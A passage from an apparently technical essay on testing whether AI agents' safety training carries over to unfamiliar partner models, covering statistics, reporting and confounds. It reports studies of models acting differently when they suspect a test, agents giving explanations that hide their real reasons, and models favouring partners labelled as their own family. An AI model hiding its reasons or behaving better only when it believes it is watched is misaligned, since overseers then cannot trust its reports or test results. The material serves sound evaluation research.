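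The transfer gap in percentage points is the best main measure for most safety tests. It can be calculated even when a rate is 0% or 100%, and it converts directly to a number of harmful episodes. A gap of 4 points means that training prevents 4 fewer harmful episodes per 100 with the unfamiliar partner than with a familiar one. The tester should include this choice in the claim they write before the first test.

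The change in log-odds makes a good second measure because it is less affected by a high starting score. For experiments on drug combinations, *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* similarly recommends using log-odds by default for scores with a fixed minimum and maximum, and reporting results on at least two scales when the right one is uncertain. If the gap's direction differs between the two measures, as it does for LLaMA, the tester should report that the direction depends on the measure.

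All four harm rates should appear beside the gap. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* recommends giving both absolute and relative effects, since relative effects tend to be more stable across different baselines but can make a rare outcome seem more important than it is. For example, cutting leaks from 2 in 10,000 episodes to 1 in 10,000 halves the harm. The training with Qwen had almost the same relative effect, cutting defection from 75% of rounds to 38%, but it still left defection in more than a third of rounds.

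The harm rates also prevent a zero gap from passing as good news. Here are two invented agents:

| | Harm with familiar partner, before and after training | Harm with unfamiliar partner, before and after training | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% → 38% | 40% → 38% | 0 points |
| Agent B | 40% → 2% | 40% → 6% | 4 points |

Agent A has a perfect transfer gap of zero because its training hardly improved its behavior with either partner. Agent B loses some of its improvement with the unfamiliar partner, but it still causes less than a sixth as much harm with that partner as Agent A does. The gap would also be zero if training made an agent worse by the same amount with both partners.

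*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* guards against this by discarding programs that play badly with their own copies before comparing the rest with other programs. A safety tester can similarly set a minimum safety gain with familiar partners and a maximum harm rate with unfamiliar ones beforehand. An agent that falls short of the minimum gain has too little improvement to transfer, and any agent that exceeds the maximum harm rate is unsafe with unfamiliar partners, even if its gap is small.

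## Uncertainty and honest reporting with few model families

As an invented example, suppose the developer of the office agent leaves each of four model families out of training in turn. When the agent hasn't practised with a family, it leaks the customer's file more often than agents that have, by 2, 5, 9 or 20 percentage points depending on the family, an average of 9. For each family, the developer ran 500 episodes with the agent that hadn't practised with it and 500 with agents that had, so each side of the comparison has 2,000 episodes in total.

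So many episodes make the average look precise. But a claim about families the developer hasn't tested rests on only four observations.

### Two intervals for one average

With harm rates near 20%, treating every episode as a separate observation gives a 95% margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.20 \times 0.80}{2000}} \approx 0.025,$$

or 2.5 points, and an interval from 6.5 to 11.5.

Treating each family as one observation gives a much wider interval. The four losses have a standard deviation of 7.9 points, so the standard error of their average is $7.9/\sqrt{4} = 3.9$. Because four values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the multiplier comes from the *t* distribution and is 3.18 instead of 1.96. The margin grows to 12.5 points, and the interval runs from −3.5 to 21.5.

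The pooled interval estimates the average loss for these agents with these four families. If the developer repeated the test with fresh episodes, the average loss would probably be close to 9 again. That is enough for a company whose product can only connect to those four. The family interval estimates the average loss across families like these, and it includes zero.

A customer usually connects one new model, though, rather than an average of many. The margin for the loss with a single new family is $3.18 \times 7.9 \times \sqrt{1 + 1/4} = 28$ points, which gives a range from −19 to 37, so wide that it is nearly useless as a forecast.

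*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction for test questions. It separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

Extra episodes help only with the narrower claim. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks, many of which had tried only two or three harnesses, and found the same problem there. Where the shortage of harnesses was the main source of uncertainty, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097, on a scale from 0 to 1.

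The four families are not a random sample, and neither interval corrects for that. The developer probably chose them because they were popular, cheap or easy to run. The family interval applies to new families only if they resemble those four, which cannot be checked with a formula.

### Five sources of variation

A measured loss can change because the developer tested different families, different models within a family, different training seeds, different scenarios, or simply different episodes. Each source adds its variance, divided by the number of examples tested, to the variance of the average. Here is an invented breakdown for a test with two models per family, three seeds per training run and four scenarios:

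| Source | Standard deviation, in points | Number tested | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 6 | 4 | 9.0 |
| Models within a family | 4 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Training seeds | 3 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Scenarios | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Episodes | 40 | 2,000 on each side | 1.6 |

The contributions add up to 17.35, which gives a standard error of 4.2 points. Ten times as many episodes would lower it only to 4.0. Spreading the original episodes over eight families would lower it to 3.4 but would also double the number of training runs.

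The family interval already reflects most of these sources, because differences between models, seeds and episodes all affect the four losses. It doesn't cover the choice of scenarios, since every family faced the same ones, so strictly it applies only to new families in those scenarios.

Two models from one family shouldn't count as two observations here, because the developer left whole families out of training. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to analysing grouped data, advises against using units smaller than those to which the researcher assigned the treatment. If a lineage check shows that two of the four families learned from the same teacher model, even four observations may be too many.

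### Methods for grouped data

The usual remedy for grouped data is a *clustered standard error*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for questions that share a passage of text:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{k \in g}(y_k - \bar{y})\Big)^2}.$$

Here $y_k$ is the score on question $k$, $\bar{y}$ is the average score, $n$ is the number of questions, and the inner sum covers the questions in group $g$. When scores within a group tend to be high or low together, their differences from the average add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test, accounting for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

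A *clustered bootstrap* draws whole groups at random with replacement, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) resamples 47 task templates this way instead of the 201 tasks built from them. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times each. Its intervals based on tasks are typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that treat every attempt as independent.

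Both methods need more than a handful of groups. Applied to the four losses, they give intervals that are too narrow:

| Method | 95% interval for the average loss |
|---|---|
| Pooled episodes | 6.5 to 11.5 |
| Clustered standard error, with the usual multiplier of 1.96 | 2.3 to 15.7 |
| Clustered bootstrap | 3.5 to 16.3 |
| *t* interval from the four losses | −3.5 to 21.5 |

A bootstrap average can't fall below the smallest observed loss or rise above the largest. When all four families show positive losses, the bootstrap interval therefore excludes zero, even if the evidence is weak. If each family were equally likely to show a positive or a negative loss, all four would be positive one time in 16.

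*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested bootstrap intervals on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Intervals that should have contained a model's true score 95% of the time did so 82% of the time when 40 tasks came from four repositories, 53% with two, and never with one.

Qiu corrected this by estimating from earlier results how similar scores from one source tend to be, then widening the ordinary interval to match. On the tests with few sources, this brought coverage of a model's average success rate back to between 93% and 98%. A developer who has tested earlier agents with many partner families could use those results to widen a new agent's interval in the same way.

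A *mixed model* estimates several sources of variation at once. For the leave-one-family-out experiment, it could be

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{harm}) = \mu + a_j + b_f + c_s + (\delta + d_f)\,x_{jf}.$$

The logit is the log-odds. The terms $a_j$, $b_f$ and $c_s$ are the effects of focal agent $j$, partner family $f$ and scenario $s$. These effects are *crossed*, because every agent meets every family in every scenario. The indicator $x_{jf}$ is 1 if agent $j$ trained without family $f$ and 0 otherwise. So $\delta$ is the average loss on the log-odds scale, and $d_f$ is the difference between the loss for family $f$ and that average.

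The model treats $a_j$, $b_f$, $c_s$ and $d_f$ as random draws and estimates how much each varies. Psychologists' social relations model does the same with the row and column effects described earlier. Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, shows why comparing row averages isn't enough. In an example with six people, the row effects have a variance of 1.772, but some of that arises because each person met only five others. Correcting for this leaves 1.306. Kenny also points out that separating a true pair effect from chance requires repeated measurements.

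The interval for a new family depends on $d_f$, the term that lets the loss differ between families. Without it, the interval shrinks to roughly the pooled one, even if each family has its own baseline, $b_f$. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) makes the related point that separate baselines for groups of questions contribute little when every model answers the same groups.

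Four families are too few to estimate how much $d_f$ varies. Even for the simple standard deviation of 7.9 points, the 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 29. When the variance is near zero, its estimate can also be negative, and Kenny notes that analysts usually set negative estimates to zero. Doing so here would remove $d_f$ from the model and bring back the false precision.

The software may also fail to find a stable answer. For this reason, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) replaces mixed models with clustered standard errors. Hardy and colleagues stabilised their mixed models with prior assumptions about the variances, but caution that such assumptions can't replace missing comparisons.

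No fixed number of families makes these methods reliable. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference*, 20 groups can be enough in favourable cases, while 200 can be too few in bad ones, and testers should be especially careful with 12 or fewer. With that few families, the developer should report every family's loss, the *t* interval, and the average with each family removed in turn. In this example, the average falls to 5.3 without the worst family and rises to 11.3 without the best.

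### When no harm occurs

Each cell in Jain and colleagues' security matrix contained 105 battles. Suppose an agent came through a cell like that without a single failure. The usual formula would give a margin of zero, as if the agent could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe this problem and recommend other intervals for small tests, including the Wilson interval. With no failures in $n$ episodes, its upper end is

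$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2},$$

which is 3.5% for 105 episodes. A tester who wants only an upper limit can instead find the harm rate $p$ at which $(1-p)^{105} = 0.05$, which is 2.8%.

The result of no failures rules out harm rates above about 3% with that partner in those scenarios, at 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out a rate of 1 in 100, because an agent that failed that often would still pass 35% of such tests. Ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

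Even the 3% limit holds only if the battles are independent. The 105 battles were five attempts at each of 21 scenarios. If all five attempts at a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 21 independent observations, and the upper limit would be 13%.

If the agent has no failures in 105 episodes with a familiar partner and none in 105 with an unfamiliar one, the true failure rates could still differ by about 3.5 points in either direction. Similarly, if four randomly chosen families caused no harm, up to 53% of all families could still be harmful, by the same calculation that gave 31% for eight partners.

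### Showing that there is no important gap

The average loss of 9 points isn't statistically significant when model families are the unit of analysis (*p* = 0.11). It would be a mistake to report this as "we found no transfer gap", because a test with too few observations can miss a large difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls this mistake one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

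An *equivalence test* requires positive evidence that the gap is small. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) advises researchers to choose a margin beforehand, based on the smallest effect that would matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a gap larger than the margin in either direction. At the 5% level, the result passes if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the negative and positive margins.

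Suppose the developer decided before testing that a loss of 5 points, or five extra leaks per 100 episodes, would matter. The table compares the four losses above with another invented set:

| Losses with the four families | Average | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9, 20 | 9 | −0.3 to 18.3 | No | No |
| 0, 1, 3, 4 | 2 | −0.1 to 4.1 | No | Yes |

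An ordinary significance test gives the same result for both sets, but only the losses of 0, 1, 3 and 4 support a claim that the average loss is small. If the developer only wants to claim that the average loss is below 5 points, and doesn't mind if the agent does better with new families, checking the upper end of the interval is enough.

Testers have to set the equivalence margin before seeing the results, because afterward they can always find one wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins from its own data, so it calls them exclusion bounds, which rule out larger effects but don't establish equivalence. Setting a margin in advance seems to be rare. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found no numerical margin stated beforehand for any of them.

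The unit matters here too. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two measuring methods across ten models and uses the ten models as its observations. Singh gives a formula for the number of observations a test needs:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\,\mathrm{sd}}{m}\right)^2,$$

where $m$ is the margin and $\mathrm{sd}$ the standard deviation. It assumes a true difference of zero and an 80% chance of passing. With a standard deviation of 7.9 points between families, showing that the average loss is below 5 points would take about 16 families. A developer with four can pass only if the losses are much more alike.

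### Common misreports

An average can pass an equivalence test, or look harmless, while one partner does badly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models in several harnesses, with an equivalence margin of 2 points set in advance. Two harnesses passed on average. A third, which splits a question into parts, lowered safety by 7.3 points overall, but its effect varied widely between models. On a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, this third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Transfer results are therefore hard to trust without a score for each partner.

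Leaving out a partner with bad results has a similar effect. Without the worst family, the office agent's average loss would be 5.3 points instead of 9. Readers can often catch this by comparing the results with the dated test plan, or by looking for families that were used in training but have no column in the results. If there is no plan, researchers should explain why a popular model is missing.

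Dropped runs tend to show up as uneven episode counts. Suppose 40 of 500 episodes time out and the agent leaks the file in 23 of the other 460. The reported harm rate is 5.0%, but it would be 12.6% if every timed-out episode counted as a leak. Publishing both figures shows how much the exclusions could change the result. It also helps to report training runs that the developer abandoned, because a method that fails on one seed in three is less reliable than its two good runs suggest.

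Scoring rules can matter even more. Singh changed only the filter that extracts a model's final answer from its text, and measured accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Gringras repeated the main analysis under 18 combinations of choices, including different ways of handling answers that the software couldn't read. A safety tester can likewise repeat the analysis with different rules for scoring timeouts, refusals and unclear verdicts.

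"No significant gap" is a warning sign when the report gives neither an equivalence margin nor a confidence interval. With only four model families, it usually means the test was too small to show whether a gap exists.

A closed model that changed during the test is harder to spot. Possible signs are a jump in the results partway through, or a report that gives a product name without a version or date. The developer can check for changes by running the same 100 episodes with the untrained agent and each hosted partner on the first and last days. At harm rates near 20%, only a change of about 11 percentage points or more would stand out from chance, so a stable result doesn't prove that the model stayed the same.

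### A specimen report

These tables show how the developer could report the office agent's results, using invented models and figures. The first table gives harm rates in percent. For each family, the rate for the agent trained without that family is in bold. The loss is the bold rate minus the average rate for the other three trained agents.

| Partner family | Untrained agent | Trained without A | Trained without B | Trained without C | Trained without D | Loss |
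|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | **12** | 9 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 38 | 13 | **19** | 14 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 45 | 16 | 17 | **26** | 18 | 9 |
| D | 55 | 20 | 21 | 22 | **41** | 20 |

The second table describes the partners, which the developer tested from 2 to 13 November 2026. The lineage grade is the lowest grade between the partner and any model used in training the agent that missed it. The last two columns also refer to that agent and include the untrained agent's benign-task score for comparison.

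| Partner model | Lineage grade | Benign-task score, untrained → trained | Excluded episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Chat, version of 4 September 2026 | Shared teacher or data | 97% → 94% | 0 of 500 |
| B-Pro, version of 9 October 2026 | Unknown | 96% → 92% | 3 of 500 (crashes) |
| C-Flash, weights released 18 September 2026 | No known shared lineage | 96% → 95% | 0 of 500 |
| D-Max, version of 21 October 2026 | Unknown | 95% → 90% | 12 of 500 (timeouts) |

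The text beside the tables could read:

> Safety training reduced harm with all four model families, including when the agent had not trained with them. Leaving a family out of training raised the harm rate by an average of 9 percentage points (95% interval −3.5 to 21.5, based on four families). This result did not meet our preset margin of 5 points. The worst partner was D-Max, with harm in 41% of the original episodes and 39% of 500 new ones. Counting D-Max's timeouts as harmful would raise the 41% to 42%.

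The small loss with A-Chat deserves some caution because of its lineage grade.

Miller recommends printing the number of groups beside the number of questions, and Singh asks testers to release individual results so that others can check them. Along with the preset margin, a report on unfamiliar partners should include:

- the dated version of every model, and the dates of the test;
- each partner's lineage grade;
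- the untrained agent's score with every partner in the same seat;
- every cell of the matrix, with the numbers of episodes, seeds and families;
- the worst partner's score, and its score in fresh episodes;
- the benign-task score for every partner;
- every excluded episode, training run and partner, with the reason.

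## Finding out what caused a gap

In the specimen report, leaving family D out of training raised the harm rate with D-Max by 20 points. The agent may have learned to refuse only the kinds of request its training partners made, misread D-Max's messages, or reacted to the name "D-Max" at the top of them. The developer needs to know which, because fixing narrow training requires more varied training partners, while a problem with the format or the name may need only a small change to the harness.

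The possible causes of a gap depend on the comparison. Leaving a family out keeps the partner the same, so D-Max's skill alone can't create a loss. Its message format, wording and name can, because only some of the agents have seen them before. When a transfer gap is measured between two different partners, any difference between them could have caused it.

### Rival causes and their controls

An agent trained on plain sentences may overlook a line containing an outside address if a partner in another harness sends its requests as structured data. To check this, the tester can save the partner's messages, rewrite them in the familiar format without changing their content, and replay both versions. Any difference in harm then comes from the format. If there is a difference, the tester should confirm it in live episodes, with a program translating between the two agents.

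A gap can also appear because the unfamiliar partner is more capable, since stronger attackers succeed more often. The tester can choose familiar and unfamiliar partners with similar benchmark scores, but a general benchmark may be a poor measure of how well a model persuades. The tester can also compare the untrained agent's harm rates with the two partners. If the rates are similar, the partners were about equally difficult before training.

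Partners that refuse or stall are easier to overlook. Suppose training cuts leaks from 40% to 10% with a familiar partner, and does the same with an unfamiliar partner whenever that partner finishes the task. If the unfamiliar partner stalls in 40% of episodes, and nothing leaks in those, the overall leak rates with it are 24% before training and 6% after. The safety gain is then 18 points instead of 30, so the test shows a 12-point gap even though the training carried over completely.

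*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) describes a similar case, in which two agents shared a pair of processors. One agent held every slot, and the other could finish nothing unless the first gave some up. Agents gave up 9.9% of their jobs on average when the partner was Grok 4.3, and between 21.2% and 27.6% when it was one of four other models. Grok asked for processor time in only 23% of its runs, while the others asked in 86% to 100%, so the gap may reflect how rarely Grok asked rather than a bias against it.

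The control is to report a score for completed episodes alongside the score for all episodes. It shouldn't replace the overall score, because completed episodes aren't a random sample. If a partner gives up because the agent refused it, dropping the episode removes one of the agent's successes. Exclusions can also affect some models more than others. Cassel and colleagues discarded runs in which tampering had distorted the results, which removed 18 of Gemini's 100 runs as the slot holder but only 5 or 6 runs for each of three of the other models.

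To test whether wording caused the gap, the tester can have another model paraphrase every message from both the familiar and unfamiliar partners into one style. Both sets need paraphrasing because it can soften a threat or drop a detail, which should affect both partners equally. Someone should check a sample to make sure the harmful request is still there.

### Reactions to the partner's name

Many harnesses identify the partner model to the agent, and several studies show that this information alone can change the agent's behaviour. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The researchers changed only the peers' labels and a sentence stating which group the model belonged to.

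The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time with unlabelled peers and 16.4% of the time when the peers were labelled as coming from the model's own family. That increase wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.086), though 10 of the 12 models switched more often with the label. One small Llama model, which was unusually easy to sway without labels, accounts for the lack of significance. Excluding it makes the increase 4.4 points and clearly significant, but the researchers could only have identified it as an outlier after seeing the results.

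The evidence that models discount outsiders is stronger. When the peers were labeled as GPT models, the rate fell significantly, to 6.9%. However, GPT was the only outside family, so the models may have been reacting to GPT in particular. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the effects of group labels.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma et al., 2026) studied labels in groups of 9 to 25 live agents from up to five families. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In another, they voted one another out. The group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained anything by siding with its own family.

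Some groups saw no family names, some saw the true names, and some saw shuffled names. The researchers measured how closely the factions matched the families, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. In leader elections with nine agents, three from each family, the score was 0.08 without names and 0.53 with true names. With shuffled names, the factions matched the false names (0.35) much better than the true families (0.10). Factions also formed when arbitrary colours replaced the family names, so the reputations of particular companies can't be the whole explanation.

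Across the tasks that required agreement, success fell from 96% without names to 81% with them. Del Giudice and colleagues also checked whether writing style could be responsible. Each model predicted messages from its own family slightly better, but the difference was the same regardless of the labels, so it can't explain why the factions matched the names even when the names were false.

Cassel and colleagues most directly separated the effect of the partner's name from that of its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 held a purchasing budget, and its partner had none. Funding the partner's whole list cost $1,987 and meant giving up at least one item from Claude's own list. The partner was either another Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and Claude saw either its partner's true name or the other model's. The partner always saw its own true name, whichever name Claude saw. The table shows how often Claude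 gave the money, with 80 sessions per cell.

| Partner's actual model | Shown as Claude Opus 4.8 | Shown as GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 26.3% |

The column averages are 55.0% for partners shown as Claude and 20.6% for those shown as GPT. The row averages are 36.9% for actual Claude partners and 38.8% for actual GPT partners. Changing the displayed name therefore made a difference of about 34 points, while changing the actual model made a difference of about 2. In the processor experiment, all the names were true, so a reaction to Grok's name could have contributed to its low share, though its reluctance to ask is probably the main explanation.

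A model's behavior can also depend on how similar it is told its partner is. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), nine models played a one-round prisoner's dilemma after receiving a score for how similar the other player was. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but never at 100%. A prompt that describes the partner as "another assistant like you" could therefore affect the result even if it doesn't name the model.

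None of these studies measured harm, but they suggest that a visible name could hide a transfer gap as well as create one. If the office agent trusts models from its own family more, it may grant more harmful requests from a familiar partner, and removing the names would make the gap larger. Hiding the names shows whether they affect the result. Swapping them, as Cassel and colleagues did, also shows how much of the gap comes from the name and how much from the partner's behaviour.

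### Why asking the agent isn't enough

An agent's explanation of what it did may leave out the real reason, so it can't replace these controls. In Cassel and colleagues' original purchasing sessions, Claude's visible text never gave the partner's identity as a reason. They then reran the sessions between two Claude agents and collected summaries of Claude's reasoning. The summaries mentioned the partner's identity in 20 of 40 sessions, and in 10 they indicated that it had changed Claude's decision.

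*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) shows that an agent's explanation of its own behavior can be misleading. In one experiment, personal agents divided up work for four colleagues. One of them, Alice, privately wanted to avoid working with Bob. Her agent could also accept a request for a 4 pm meeting that clashed with the first meeting of Bob's project. In 28 of 70 runs, the agent explicitly cited the clash as a reason for not joining the project. The researchers then removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob but kept the meeting request. In 58 of 62 runs, her agent moved or declined the 4 pm meeting, and she joined the project every time. This control showed that the main cause was her wish to avoid Bob, although her agent had blamed the calendar.

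### Partners swapped mid-conversation

Replacing a familiar partner halfway through a conversation isn't a clean test, though it might save time, because a model that takes over a conversation tends to pick up habits from it.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had one model begin a series of linked tasks, such as buying compatible products, and another finish it using the first model's full history. They measured how far the new model's habits moved towards the old one's:

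$$\pi = \frac{v_{\text{after swap}} - v_{\text{new}}}{v_{\text{old}} - v_{\text{new}}}.$$

Here $v_{\text{new}}$ and $v_{\text{old}}$ are the new and old models' usual values for some habit when each works from its own history. For example, if the new model usually uses 4 words per search, the old one uses 10, and the new one uses 7 after the swap, then $\pi$ is 0.5. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the new model has fully adopted the old one's habit.

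When Qwen3.5-27B took over shopping tasks from the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it mentioned budgets and checked its work far less than usual, at nearly the smaller model's rate. Models generally did better after taking over from a stronger model and worse after a weaker one. This held even when Choi and colleagues compared only histories with the same successes and failures, so inherited mistakes can't fully explain such effects. Removing the old model's reasoning or summarising the history made the new model less likely to adopt the old model's habits.

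These experiments replaced the model doing the task, but a new partner that continues another partner's conversation is in much the same position. If it imitates the familiar partner, the measured transfer gap will be too small. The office agent can also still see its own earlier refusals, which may make it refuse more consistently. Each partner should therefore start with a fresh conversation. If the product changes partners midway, that needs a separate test that includes a comparison where a new copy of the same partner takes over.

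### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. This could produce a gap if one partner makes the scenario look more artificial than another. A script that claims a manager's approval in the same words every time might reveal the test, making the agent look safer than it would be with a customer's model. An agent that has practised with copies of itself thousands of times might also recognise the familiar partner as a sign of a test.

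How often models mention such a suspicion varies widely. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found it in 19% of hazardous episodes with a single exchange and 6% of those where the model controlled the robot step by step. Most of these episodes involved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Cassel and colleagues found it in fewer than 1% of their transcripts. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model voices such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models.

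It is less clear how much the suspicion changes behaviour. In the robot tests, DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But this doesn't show that suspicion made the model act more safely, because an obviously dangerous request could prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, but decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

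Experiments that manipulate a model's suspicion that it is being tested give mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which suspicion had little effect on open-weight models' behaviour and another in which it raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate. What the model thinks the test is for may explain some of the disagreement. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. Inserting such thoughts into responses that had none shifted compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases.

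Some researchers suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested by altering its internal activity, but *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that some of the neurons involved also affect refusal. An agent that becomes less safe after such a change may be less inclined to refuse, whatever it believes about the test. Counting only the suspicions that a model writes down can also miss effects on its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations can make models safer in tests even when they never mention being tested.

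A more practical control is to keep the partner the same and vary how artificial the scenario looks. If obvious signs of a test hardly change the harm rate with either partner, recognizing the test probably didn't cause the gap. The tester should also report how often each agent voiced a suspicion that it was being tested with each partner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly advises readers to interpret an absence of observed failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

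### A 12-point gap, step by step

In an example with invented figures, training cuts the office agent's leak rate from 40% to 10% with a familiar partner, but only from 36% to 18% with an unfamiliar one. The safety gains are 30 and 18 points, so the transfer gap is 12 points. The partners have similar benchmark scores, but the unfamiliar one stalls in 10% of episodes. The developer adds one control at a time and retests both the trained and untrained agents whenever a control changes what they see. With the familiar partner, the leak rates stay at 40% and 10% throughout.

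| Controls so far | Leaks with the unfamiliar partner, untrained → trained | Gap, in points | Share of the 12 points explained by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% → 18% | 12 | |
| Count only completed episodes | 40% → 20% | 10 | 17% |
| Also use the familiar message format | 40% → 17% | 7 | 25% |
| Also show the familiar partner's name | 40% → 13% | 3 | 33% |
| Also paraphrase all messages into one style | 40% → 12% | 2 | 8% |

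In completed episodes, the untrained agent leaks equally often with both partners, so the unfamiliar partner doesn't seem harder in general. The last 2 points, or 17% of the gap, remain unexplained. They could come from a real failure of the training to carry over, or from a cause nobody tested.

The shares depend on the order of the controls. Here is the gap in completed episodes, before paraphrasing, for every combination of format and name:

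| | Partner's real name | Familiar partner's name |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's original format | 10 | 4 |
| Familiar format | 7 | 3 |

If the developer changes the format first, the format accounts for 3 points and the name for 4. If the developer changes the name first, the name accounts for 6 and the format for 1. Perhaps an odd format matters mainly when the agent also sees an unfamiliar name. Averaging the two orders gives 2 points for the format and 5 for the name, but the range is more informative.

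Four controls have 16 possible combinations, which is usually too many to test. Testing each control alone and then all four together requires fewer runs. If the separate effects add up to roughly the joint effect, the order of the controls probably matters little.

With 5,000 episodes for each agent at each step, the 95% margin for the effect of changing the format or the name is about 2.5 points. In the first table, those two effects are large enough to distinguish from chance, but the 1-point effect of wording isn't, and the remaining 2-point gap could also be due to chance. The developer could reasonably start by hiding partners' names and translating their messages into the familiar format. The developer would then need to retest the agent in the changed harness.

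### Testing the parts as well as the encounter

Each of these controls can take thousands of episodes, and the result applies to only one partner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes measuring the capabilities and propensities that shape an agent's behaviour instead of judging it by simulated encounters. A capability is something an agent can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. For example, an agent may be able to deceive its partner but rarely do so.

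The Foundation has several objections to simulated encounters. Simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma leave out too much to predict behaviour in real settings, while complex scenarios make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Small changes in framing can alter a model's choices, and its training data probably included discussions of the classic games. An agent may look cooperative only because it isn't skilled enough to exploit its partner. It may also recognise an artificial scenario as a test.

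The alternative requires both research on how each property affects the outcome of interactions and tests of whether a given agent has it. The Foundation's list of properties includes how well an agent judges whether others are trustworthy, how easily others can exploit it, and whether it treats partners differently for irrelevant reasons. A tester could check whether the office agent finds the recipient's address in an unfamiliar format, verifies claims of approval, and gives the same answer when only the sender's name changes. Short tests like these can use many tasks, and some may be harder to recognise as tests.

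There is some evidence that simple measurements can predict behaviour in more complex work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models in six economic games and then in teams that analysed data on a shared budget. Behaviour in the games predicted the accuracy, quality and completeness of the teams' reports, even after the researchers controlled for general ability. The games were typically 67 times faster to run than the team tasks. This result counts somewhat against the Foundation's distrust of simple games, but the study measured report quality, so it isn't evidence that such tests predict safety.

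A property measured in one setting may not appear in another. Cassel and colleagues found that Claude preferred its own family in five of seven settings, though one of those five results didn't hold up when they repeated the test. Claude showed almost no preference when it managed another agent or saw a peer struggling with a task. Testing impartiality only in those two settings would have falsely reassured the developer.

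The Foundation acknowledges that a list of properties may omit something important or define it badly, and it recommends testing predictions in simulations. A developer could test predictions about the office agent in the same way. If the short tests show that the agent rarely verifies claims of approval, the developer should predict, before running the cross-play matrix, that it will leak more files to partners that make such claims. If it leaks just as many to partners that never mention approval, the agent has a weakness that the short tests didn't detect.

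## What studies of trained agents have found

Several research groups have trained language models to cooperate with other agents or to resist harmful requests, and have reported that the improvement held up in tests. In most of these tests, the partner was a copy of the trained agent or another agent built on the same base model. The tests usually introduced only new requests or a new method of attack.

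### A bargaining game with greedy partners

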